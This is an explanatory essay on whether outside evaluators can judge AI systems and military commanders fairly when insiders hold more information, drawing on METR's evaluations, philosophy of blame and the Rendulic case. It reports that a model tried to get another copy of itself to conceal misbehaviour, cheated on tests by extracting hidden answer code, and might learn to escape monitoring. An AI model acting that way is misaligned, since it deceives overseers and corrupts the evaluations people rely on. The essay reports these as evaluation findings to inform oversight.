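# Fairness of external evaluation when insiders know more than the evaluator

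## Who knows what when an AI system is evaluated

In an external evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), people outside the organisation that builds or uses an AI system judge the system, or a decision that someone made with its help. These evaluators usually know less than insiders, whose positions let them see what outsiders cannot. Insiders include the developer who trained the system, the operator who runs it, and the commander who ordered its use. Privileged knowledge is relevant information that an insider has and the evaluator lacks. The information gap is the difference between what the insider and the evaluator know about the system or decision being judged.

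When insiders know more than the evaluator, an evaluation can be unfair in either direction. An evaluator who misses an important fact may condemn a sound system, or blame someone for a decision that was reasonable given what that person knew. An insider who withholds damaging facts may get a good verdict that the system does not deserve. Military lawyers and economists have long argued over how an outsider can judge fairly despite knowing less, and over who should bear the consequences of that gap. The same questions became pressing for AI once a few companies were building powerful systems whose inner workings only they could examine.

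### Models, agents and evaluators

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. Training adjusts them over many rounds until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. The best-known models are large language models, which take in text and produce text. An AI agent is a model with tools attached. Software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, passes it a task, carries out the actions it proposes (such as running a program or opening a web page) and feeds the results back until the work is done.

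*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Examples include giving a model several hundred programming tasks and counting its successes, or trying to talk it into helping with a crime. Verification is the narrower task of confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, which requires more than either, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims so that other people can rely on the result.

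The developer normally tests a system first and sees the most, but it also wants to sell the system. As a result, according to Brundage and colleagues, a company's own statements draw on insider access but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of the conflict of interest but often lack the access. Governments have set up institutes to do some of the external evaluation, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

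Among the non-profit organisations that evaluate AI systems, the most relevant here is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies how far AI systems can act on their own and whether people could lose control of them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve in partnership with the developer and three, all on Chinese models, with no company involvement. It takes no payment for the work, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

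A rival company can buy access to a competitor's model like any other customer and test it. It has skills that few outsiders have and an obvious interest in the outcome. A court usually gets involved last, after some harm, and asks whether the people responsible took reasonable care. Its great advantage over a non-profit is that it can order a party to produce evidence.

### Five kinds of privileged knowledge

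Developers know how they made the system. OpenAI's system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model) for GPT-5.4 Thinking names three broad sources of training data: the public internet, partners who supply data, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists similar sources for Anthropic: web crawls, licensed data, data from its own products, examples annotated by paid workers, and synthetic data it generates. An outsider can learn from these lists what kinds of material went in, but not the particular datasets or their proportions, which could explain why a model is good at one thing and unreliable at another.

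Whoever runs a system at scale also sees how it behaves in use, over far more hours and in stranger circumstances than any test covers. Before METR published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), OpenAI told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model. In some, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator with a fixed set of tasks and a few weeks might never have seen this behaviour.

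A model's score also depends on its harness, instructions and computing budget, and the developer has usually spent months finding out which combinations work. For the same evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up the harness of Codex, its programming agent. Without such help, an evaluator may get a low score because of its own inexperience and report it as a limit of the model.

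An insider with internal test results, the kind of privileged knowledge people most often have in mind, can still be wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger that AI might take over AI research, and its argument drew partly on a survey about use of the model. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey results offered little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. An outside reader who knew only that Anthropic had internal evidence would probably have given it too much weight.

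The last kind of knowledge belongs to practised users, who may not work for the developer. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers and doctors who work with opaque AI systems (ones whose inner workings people cannot fully follow) should think of themselves as handlers, like people who work with dogs. A handler knows what a particular dog does well and when to hold it back. Wood argues that a short set of guidelines is enough for a simple, low-stakes tool, but that where lives depend on quick decisions, the skill cannot be reduced to lists of "dos and don'ts". This argument from analogy leaves open how much the skill is worth with any given system, but it does identify something that an investigator reading the manual afterwards would not have.

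### Withheld, unspoken and unknown

When an evaluator lacks a fact, there are three possible reasons, and arguments about fairness go wrong when people run them together.

The insider may know the fact and withhold it, and the reasons can be legitimate. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep back details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because publishing them would help people who want to do so. Companies also protect design choices that competitors would copy. Disclosure would close this kind of gap. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

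An insider may also know something without being able to put it into words. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Wood's handler has it, and so, presumably, does an engineer who can feel that a training run is going wrong before any chart shows it. A duty to disclose does little good here, since there is no document to hand over, but outsiders can still acquire some of this knowledge. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists among the risks of deeper access that an evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. This could happen only if evaluators pick up such knowledge by working closely with a system and its makers. A claim to have tacit knowledge is easy to make and hard to refute, though someone who really has it ought to predict the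 system's behaviour better than a novice does.

There are also facts about a model that nobody knows. Developers cannot predict everything their models will do, and Brundage and colleagues give the limits of developers' own understanding as one of two reasons why internal evaluation falls short (the other is incentives). METR's attempt to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates this. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and the estimate varied widely depending on how those attempts were counted.

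| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. OpenAI shared other benchmark scores, which helped METR reach a rough judgement that the model was not far beyond its contemporaries. But the uncertainty came from the test itself, because when a model cheats on a task, the attempt does not show whether it could have done the task without cheating. OpenAI's records may not contain the answer either.

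One side knows more than the other only when facts are withheld or knowledge is tacit. When nobody knows the answer, it makes no sense to accuse the insider of hiding it, or to assume the insider knows it and defer to them.

A developer and an outside evaluator can be equally ignorant without being equally able to find out. METR warned that if a later model shows fewer incidents of bad behaviour, it might be behaving better or it might have learned to escape the monitoring, and that working out which takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. The developer may not know the answer today, but it controls the means of finding out and can decide not to look. It has a weaker excuse for not knowing than if nobody could have answered the question.

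### What an evaluator can get at

How much of the gap an evaluator can close depends on access. The usual terms for types of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access only lets the evaluator send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input) and train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two and exposes some of the model's internals, to varying degrees. Outside-the-box access provides information about how people made the system and how they use it, from sources such as training data, documents, internal test results and staff.

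White-box access does not replace outside-the-box access. An evaluator with the full weights can search for hidden weaknesses with methods that require access to the internals, or retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities, but may still be unable to examine its training data. METR's three evaluations without company involvement covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, developers that publish their weights. An evaluator can study the internals of such a model and know nothing about the incidents its developer has seen. The practised user's skill fits none of the categories well, though time spent with staff probably comes closest.

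Casper and colleagues compare black-box evaluation to judging a piece of software without reading or changing its source code. There are so many possible inputs that evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss rare failures on inputs they never try. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model but argues that every audit should have at least that much, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Even a full description of the training process does not show what the finished model does.

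External evaluations stayed near the bottom of this range for years. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators were often restricted to black-box access, sometimes with a view of the model's written reasoning, and received limited information that they often could not verify. They typically had days rather than weeks to test a model. Apollo Research and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

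### Why METR said it had not audited anything

The difference between testing an AI system and giving assurance about it began to matter in practice with METR's earliest work. METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and changed its name in December 2023, according to its *Updates*. By then it had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and many people took this to mean that an independent auditor was watching over the leading companies. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement that was public by May 2024: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." The work had been informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations.

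The statement gave several reasons. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected its results to inform the decision to release the models. METR had also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. OpenAI's own system card for GPT-4 confirmed that access was limited. The team had seen several early versions but not the released one, which solved problems better and had a longer context length (it could take in more text at once). The team also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). According to the card, reliably judging the released model's riskier abilities would require testing that version and fine-tuning it.

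Better access would have solved only part of this problem. If an evaluator sees everything but may publish nothing, the public remains uninformed, and people who believe an auditor is checking the system will take its silence for good news. METR's disclaimer guards against that mistake. METR repeated the warning in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had shown it far more information. OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but the company had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

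External evaluators' access expanded quickly during 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by October Anthropic had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, though customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits.

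## What makes an outside judgement fair

The six METR employees who had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams still could not see the model's architecture. Some gap always remains, so if fairness required an evaluator to know everything the insider knows, no external evaluation would be fair. A usable definition therefore has to specify what evaluators owe people when they know less than insiders do.

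The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* starts from a line in the *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, which defines justice as "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". On this view, justice concerns claims that particular people can press and requires stable rules that treat like cases alike. According to the entry, people who want to act justly outside the courts must also adopt some court practices, such as gathering reliable information and allowing appeals.

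As a working definition, a judgement is fair if the evaluator applies the same rules to like cases, makes a reasonable effort to get the relevant evidence, claims no more than that evidence supports, and gives the party being judged a chance to respond. A fair judgement can still be false. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, made the same point about criminal trials, where the right result is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no set of rules guarantees it.

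### Fairness, accuracy and independence

A judgement can also be accurate without being fair. An evaluator who passes every system without testing any will usually be right if most systems are sound, but won't have considered anyone's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes related puzzles from legal philosophy, constructed by Nesson, Cohen and Thomson, in which the available evidence makes guilt or liability highly probable but a verdict against the defendant is still open to dispute. The evidence is "naked" statistics, which concern a group and contain nothing about what this defendant did.

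Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, describes a woman who finds that someone has stolen her watch. Six strangers are in the room, one of them is African American, and she believes that African Americans commit 60% of the crimes in her country. She concludes that he is probably the thief. Heydari Fard argues that she is blameworthy for thinking so even if decision theory counts the inference as rational. It may not be rational, since a group's share of all crime reveals little about six people in a room, but better statistics would not remove the objection that she has judged him by what other people did.

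When several developers' similar models have cheated on tests, that record is good evidence for predicting whether a new developer's model will cheat, and a good reason to examine it more closely. It is not enough to justify accusing the new developer of hiding something, though an evaluator may be tempted to do so.

Independence means having no stake in the outcome. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes a motive to flatter the developer but does not give METR any evidence it lacks. An independent evaluator can still be careless or lack the necessary expertise, while a rival company with an obvious interest can run a sound test and publish the method so that others can repeat it. Independence guards against one cause of unfair judgement, and it matters most when outsiders cannot check the work.

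The large, separate field of algorithmic fairness studies whether a system treats social groups equally, such as whether a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. The fairness of a system is distinct from the fairness of its evaluation, since an evaluator can fairly find that a system discriminates or unfairly clear it of discriminating.

### Who can be wronged

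The party being judged has the most obvious claim to fairness. A mistaken verdict can lose a developer sales or permission to release a model, and it can end a commander's career or send them to prison.

Competitors have a claim to fairness because readers compare verdicts even when the evaluator does not intend it. The estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was far lower when METR counted cheating attempts as failures than when it counted them as successes. If METR had used the first rule for one company and the second for another, the comparison would have been worthless, and the company judged by the stricter rule would have had a grievance even if each figure was defensible by itself. A less obvious unfairness arises when one developer hands over its incident records and another keeps them back. An evaluator who simply lists the faults it found will then make the more open developer look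 worse.

The third claim belongs to people who rely on the verdict, such as a hospital choosing a system, a regulator, or members of the public affected by it. They are usually absent from the evaluation. They need a verdict that matches the evidence and notes the gaps in it, and they have no interest in leniency or harshness for its own sake. An evaluator and a developer can both be content with an arrangement that wrongs this group, for instance if they agree on a flattering summary and keep the reservations private.

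### Forecasts and blame

A prediction about what a system will do should be judged by whether it turns out true. If an evaluator predicts that a model will not help anyone build a weapon and it does, the prediction was wrong, however sensible it looked. Whether a decision was blameworthy depends far more on what the person deciding could have known. Much of the disagreement over deferring to insiders comes from confusing the accuracy of a prediction with the blame for a decision.

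The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" that help here, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

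In the article's example, a man takes candy from a baby for his own amusement and throws it in the dirt, unaware that it contains poison. He acts wrongly in the belief-relative sense, even though he saves the child's life. Suppose instead that a kinder man lets the baby keep the candy and ignores a label reading "POISONOUS TO INFANTS". He does nothing wrong relative to his beliefs, but he acts wrongly relative to the evidence in front of him.

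A company that tests thoroughly, finds nothing and releases a model with an undetectable flaw has acted wrongly only in the fact-relative sense. If its own tests pointed to the flaw and its managers convinced themselves to dismiss the results, the release was also wrong in the evidence-relative sense, even if they sincerely believed the model was sound. In *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) objects to purely belief-relative standards because they would let people escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth for which they have overwhelming evidence.

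The evidence-relative sense fits blame best, but it must be clear whose evidence counts. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes what a person ought to do given the evidence available from what she ought to do given the evidence available to her. If one team has an alarming test result on file but the executive who approves the release has never heard of it, the company had the evidence and she did not, so the company may deserve a harsher verdict than she does. The article also considers replacing Parfit's several senses with a single one, relative to whatever is "given", but finds that this fails too. For example, what someone should do given only that she made a promise depends on whether she made it freely or under duress, which is not part of the "given". An investigator who asks what was reasonable "given only what the commander knew" will likewise have to fill in a good deal of background,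 and should do so openly.

Most theorists of responsibility agree that people who are blameless for being ignorant are also blameless for the wrong they do because of it, but they disagree about when ignorance is blameless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes some of the candidate conditions for blame. One is that a person must realise that the act is wrong all things considered, and a weaker one is that the person only needs to be capable of noticing the features that make it wrong. Military courts have settled on the Rendulic rule, under which they judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time.

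### A doctor and three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case that shows why the reasonable action can differ from the one that would in fact be best. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. One is very likely to relieve the complaint but will not cure it completely. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, reproduces a version by Michael Zimmerman that makes the partial relief certain and assigns numbers to the outcomes.

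| Option | Possible outcomes, with their values | Expected value | Value in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40), certain | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0), certain | 0 | 0 |

The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For drug A it is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. Jill should give drug B, even though she knows it is not the best drug in the cabinet. A reviewer who later learned that A was the cure and condemned her for not using it would be blaming her for refusing to gamble with the patient's life.

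More evidence would have changed the right choice only if it had raised Jill's probability that A cures above 14/15, or about 93%. If p is that probability, A beats B only when 50p − 100(1 − p) is greater than 40. If she had overlooked a journal article that would have raised p from 50% to 80%, she would have missed relevant evidence, but B would still have been the right choice.

Objectivists reject the claim that Jill ought to give B. They hold that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, so she ought to give A. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, names Fred Feldman as one philosopher who keeps to that answer in such a case. But Kiesewetter reports that objectivists usually separate what Jill ought to do from what she would deserve blame for, and grant that it would be unreasonable of her to give anything except the safe drug. Both camps therefore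 agree about blame, so an evaluator of her decision doesn't need to settle the rest of the dispute.

Mason suggests that we judge past actions for different purposes. Jill, a doctor, may later discover that blood type determines which drug works and say that drug A would have been the right one, because she wants to do better next time. Her patient, who cares whether his doctor behaves rationally, can say that she did the right thing. An accident investigation and a disciplinary hearing can likewise reach different conclusions about the same decision. Mason's own test of whether an act was right is what a reasonable person in the same position would have believed. Such a person estimates probabilities and sees what is at stake well enough, but has no exceptional powers of reasoning.

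Reasonable people sometimes cannot calculate expected values. Smith describes another doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. If Harry does nothing, the worst outcome is that she keeps the tremor and loses the use of her right foot, which Smith values at −30. The worst outcomes of the two treatments involve losing the use of a hand, and Smith values them at −110 and −160. Harry knows none of the probabilities. A senior colleague reliably tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, but doesn't give him the figures. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, to avoid the worst outcomes.

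The colleague is in effect an insider who shares a conclusion but withholds the evidence for it, a situation familiar to anyone who evaluates AI companies. Smith uses the case against Zimmerman's view that obligation consists in maximising expected value. Mason answers that if the best choice depends on a person's actual beliefs, the colleague's remark reveals only the best choice for the colleague. Either way, it would be unfair to blame Harry for failing to use probabilities that nobody gave him.

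An evaluator's verdict is a belief formed under uncertainty. *Objectivism and Perspectivism About the Epistemic Ought* (McHugh and Way, 2017) extends the dispute over Jill to what people ought to believe. An evaluator who cleared a dangerous model was wrong by the standard of truth, but may have done everything right by the standard of evidence. People deciding whether to trust the evaluator's next verdict should look at how the evaluator reached this one.

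### The sceptic's argument

The case for deferring to insiders can take a strict form:

1. A fair verdict rests on all the relevant evidence.
2. The insider holds relevant evidence that the evaluator lacks.
3. The evaluator cannot allow for what is missing.
4. So no verdict by such an evaluator is fair.

The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone. The third is included to block the obvious reply that an evaluator who knows the evidence is incomplete can adjust for it.

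Premise 1 is too strong. Courts regularly decide cases in which witnesses have died or documents have disappeared, and few people think every such verdict is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* distinguishes the probative value of evidence (how strongly it bears on the question) from its sufficiency and its degree of completeness. Evidence can be sufficient without being complete. The burden of proof fixes in advance which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the case.

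Some ignorance makes a judge fairer. In blind marking, an examiner grades papers without seeing the candidates' names. A name can be informative, since a student who wrote well last year will probably write well this year, but the mark is for this paper, and the examiner's expectations would influence it. An evaluator of AI systems can similarly have graders score answers without telling them which company's model wrote each one.

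Blinding an evaluator is fair only when it hides information that should not affect the verdict. The developer's name, for example, should not affect how a grader scores an answer. But the settings under which the model performs best are part of what the evaluator is trying to measure, so hiding them makes the result worse. The practice of hiding candidates' names from examiners therefore does not justify a developer withholding its test records.

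Premise 2 is often true, and practised users are some of the best examples. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) extend Wood's comparison with animal handlers. They argue that experienced operators learn to recognise the signs that a system is near the limit of what it can do. Wood and Rebera also treat a commander's judgement as a finite resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their view, she should avoid opaque systems by default and hand tasks to one only if she expects otherwise to run out of judgement before making the decisions that matter.

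Wood and Rebera picture a meter of how much a person has left, running from 100 down to 0. They hold that someone who delegated should end the day close to 0, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. An outside reviewer can find out how long the commander had been awake and how many decisions an hour she was making, which helps, but can't read the meter or recover her own sense of how much she had left.

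Even so, the premise supports the sceptic less than it seems to. Wood and Rebera list biases that affect people who use such systems, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and they want institutional rules as a check on snap judgements. An insider's impression is therefore evidence, but it can be mistaken. Wood and Rebera also expect users to know less than developers about how a system works, so "the insider" may be several people, each with a different part of the picture. Where nobody knows the answer, the premise is false. Missing evidence matters only if it could change the verdict, as Jill's 93% threshold shows. For example, an evaluator who has watched a model give a stranger working instructions for a serious crime does not need the training data to report that the model can do this.

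The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which is false as a general claim. An evaluator can state wider uncertainty, make the verdict conditional ("if the company's account of its monitoring is accurate"), limit it to the conditions of the test, or decline to reach one. METR did much of this when it reported GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

These remedies can produce a confidence interval that may be honest but is so wide that it gives a reader almost nothing to act on. They also work only if the evaluator has some idea of what is missing. Someone who has never heard that a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal misbehaviour will not think to allow for it, and will report a range that is too narrow. This is the sceptic's strongest argument, and it supports modest verdicts and a serious effort to find out what kinds of records exist. But the insider's own verdict should not be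 treated as fair by default, because the insider has a stake in the answer and readers cannot see the evidence behind that verdict either.

### When the insider made the gap

A developer that refuses to share its internal test results and then receives a poor verdict may be right that the evaluator did not have the full picture, but it has little ground to complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the maxim that "no man should profit by his own wrong" among the principles of corrective justice, which deals with putting wrongs right. Withholding evidence is not always a wrong, so the maxim does not always apply. Here it is enough to accept the weaker principle that someone who could have supplied the evidence, and chose not to, cannot object that the evaluator decided without it.

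Jill's case supports the same point. Kiesewetter adds a third person who knows which drug is the cure and can tell her. If that person speaks up, Jill's evidence changes and so does what she should do. If not, Jill's choice of the safe drug remains faultless. A patient unhappy with only a partial cure would have to complain about the person who kept quiet.

A commander accused over an attack may be unable to answer because the intelligence behind it is secret and revealing it is a crime. The commander did not choose this secrecy, so holding the silence against them would punish them for obeying the law. The government that classified the material, however, could declassify some of it or show it to a judge in a closed hearing. A finding against the state for failing to justify the attack can therefore be fair even when a finding against the commander would not be.

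Real cases are less clear-cut. A developer may hold customer data that privacy law forbids it to share, which puts it in something like the officer's position, and an officer may have classified a file to hide a mistake. Even a developer with a good reason to keep material from the public, such as to keep weapons information from criminals, can often show it to an evaluator who agrees not to publish it. The useful questions are who could have supplied the missing information, what harm or difficulty that would have involved, and whether sharing part of it would have been enough.

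Losing the right to complain is also a narrow penalty, because it leaves everyone else's claims intact. If an evaluator fails a sound medical system to punish its maker for secrecy, patients who would have benefited are harmed through no fault of their own. It is fairer to report what the developer withheld and count the resulting uncertainty against it. Counting that uncertainty in the developer's favour would wrong its more open competitors, who would have done better by hiding their records. Whether silence is also evidence that the hidden facts are bad is a separate question, which economists have studied closely.

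### Who bears the burden of proof

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, one side still loses, even if the evaluator declines to reach a conclusion. A model that needs approval will not be released, while one that the company may release without approval will be released anyway. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the question remains open, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be to settle it.

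Shifting the burden of proof trades one kind of error for another, while better access can reduce both. In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 80 are safe and 20 are dangerous. The evaluator classifies 60 correctly but cannot distinguish among the other 40, of which 30 are safe and 10 are dangerous. If systems pass unless someone proves them dangerous, all 40 pass, including the 10 dangerous ones. If systems fail unless the developer proves them safe, all 40 fail, including the 30 safe ones. If better access lets the evaluator correctly classify half of the unclear cases, in the same proportions, the first rule wrongly passes 5 systems and the second wrongly fails 15.

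Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, failing all 40 does less harm only if a wrongful pass is more than three times as bad as a wrongful failure. More generally, if a wrongful pass does harm P and a wrongful failure does harm F, an evaluator who wants to minimize expected harm should fail a system when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds F ÷ (F + P). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful and 10% if a wrongful pass is nine times as harmful.

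Wrongly failing a system hurts its developer and anyone who would have benefited from it, while wrongly passing one hurts people who relied on the verdict and competitors who spent money making their own systems safe. A developer will naturally emphasise the first error and a safety campaigner the second, even if both have read the evidence correctly.

Forecasts and blame call for different rules about who has to prove what. A criminal court puts the burden of proof on the accuser and sets a high standard, because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show the regulator that it is safe and works, since a delay usually does less damage than a poisonous drug. By the same reasoning, the developer of a potentially dangerous AI system should have to show that it is safe enough to release, while someone who accuses the developer's staff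 of recklessness should have to prove it. A model can fail an evaluation because there is too little evidence that it is safe, even if nobody did anything wrong.

Putting the burden on the developer also gives the party with the evidence a reason to produce it. This does not help when there is no evidence to produce. An operator who knows a machine by feel but cannot explain that knowledge, or a laboratory facing a question that nobody can yet answer, will fail under such a rule however willing they are to help. Caution may justify that outcome when a product is being judged, but not when a person is accused of a crime. A commander who is not allowed to reveal secret intelligence has the strongest claim that the burden should stay with the accuser.

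## Judging commanders by what they knew

Someone who judges a commander after a battle has time, archives and knowledge of the outcome that the commander lacked, but doesn't know some of what the commander saw, because it left no record or the army keeps it secret.

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought against Napoleon, wrote a chapter of *On War* in the 1820s on "criticism", his word for the study and judgement of past campaigns. He advises a critic who wants to praise or blame a general to collect everything the general knew, along with his motives, and to leave out whatever the general could not have known, "above all, the result". He adds that no critic can fully manage this, because minor circumstances leave no trace and generals hide their motives or misrepresent them in memoirs. It is even harder for the critic to set aside his own extra knowledge. To decide what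 the general ought to have thought likely, he has to weigh guesses that someone could have made at the time, when he already knows which of them came true.

His longest example is Napoleon Bonaparte's advance into Austria in 1797. Bonaparte, who commanded the French Army of Italy, attacked Archduke Charles at the river Tagliamento before Austrian reinforcements could arrive from the Rhine. The Archduke had too few men to resist, so he withdrew and left the Alpine passes open. Bonaparte then pushed on towards the heart of Austria to help two other French armies on the Rhine and link up with them. Given what he knew, this made sense. But the Directory, the government in Paris, could see that the advance was extremely hazardous, because the Rhine armies would not be ready to move for six weeks. In the meantime the Austrians might have brought troops from the Rhine, destroyed Bonaparte's army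 and won the campaign.

Clausewitz then adds that Austria had no reserves between the Archduke and Vienna, so the advance threatened the capital and might force the Austrians to make peace. The same march looks sound, then reckless, then possibly sound again as the critic learns more. Bonaparte deserves credit for threatening Vienna only if he had reason to know that the city was exposed and that Austria would make concessions to save it. A critic told to "take the insider's point of view" would have to ask which insider, because the general and his government each knew things the other did not.

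Clausewitz wanted critics to consider options the general had not thought of, because an outsider can sometimes see one that every insider missed. In July 1796 Bonaparte abandoned his siege of Mantua to defeat the approaching Austrian columns one at a time. Everyone admired the victories, but he lost his siege guns, and a town that would soon have fallen held out for six more months. Clausewitz thought that 40,000 French soldiers behind fortified lines around Mantua could have held off the 50,000 Austrians coming to relieve it. Armies had often used such lines successfully a century earlier, but the method had gone so far out of fashion that no critic had considered it. But Clausewitz also expected critics to name a better course before condemning the general's, and not to pretend that they would have seen it at the time.

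Clausewitz also gives the result a limited role in judging a commander. In 1805, 1807 and 1809 Bonaparte gambled that a defeated emperor would make peace, and he was right. In 1812 he made the same gamble at Moscow, and Tsar Alexander refused. Because nobody can trace what decided the matter in each emperor's mind, Clausewitz relies on the results to conclude that Bonaparte judged his opponents correctly the first three times and wrongly the fourth. But he rejects the conclusion that the three earlier campaigns must have been reckless because the fourth failed.

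### The Rendulic case

A similar principle entered the law in 1948, when a US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals in the Hostage case. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, had commanded the 20th Mountain Army in Lapland. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces what the judges said about him.

In September 1944 Finland, until then Germany's ally, made peace with the Soviet Union and gave the German troops two weeks to leave, which was impossible. Two of Rendulic's three corps had to travel about 1,000 kilometres over poor roads to reach Norway, under Soviet attack. In mid-October Germany recalled his four best divisions, roughly halving the army's strength. As the army withdrew through Finnmark, in far northern Norway, his troops removed the population and destroyed the housing, bridges, ports and communication lines. The Soviet army did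 not follow as far as he had expected.

The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the evidence might well show that the destruction had been militarily unnecessary, but they considered how the situation had looked to Rendulic at the time. He knew that the Soviets had excellent troops, several land routes and enough ships to land behind his lines. He knew little about their intentions, because extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. Gun emplacements and foxholes left in the province showed that his army had expected an attack. The judges decided that he could "honestly conclude" that the destruction was necessary. They found that he might have been mistaken but had committed no crime, and acquitted him on this part of the charges. They convicted him on three other counts, which included the murder of civilians.

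Historians have since cast doubt on the facts behind the acquittal. In the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), the lawyer Nobuo Hayashi summarises a book on the case that he edited with Carola Lingaas. Documents from 1944 suggest that Rendulic thought it necessary to destroy some of the region, but not to devastate all of it or force everyone out. The plan to do so came from Terboven, the head of the German occupation in Norway, who feared that the Norwegian government would return from exile and take over a liberated north. Hitler approved it on 28 October, and Rendulic passed the order to his units the next day.

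The prosecutors did not ask Rendulic why he had not adjusted the destruction to the threat, which varied by place and changed over the following weeks. The judges seem to have accepted his description of the danger without question. Bones and Hatlehol (2024) argue in *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage* that the tribunal did not consider all the available information. They also point out that 500 days earlier another Nuremberg tribunal had convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts.

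In the case that gave the Rendulic rule its name, the judges may therefore have deferred to an insider who was not telling them the truth. Hayashi does not think this discredits the rule. Judging people by what they could have known at the time is a sound principle, and the judges could have applied it while disbelieving Rendulic's account of what he had thought.

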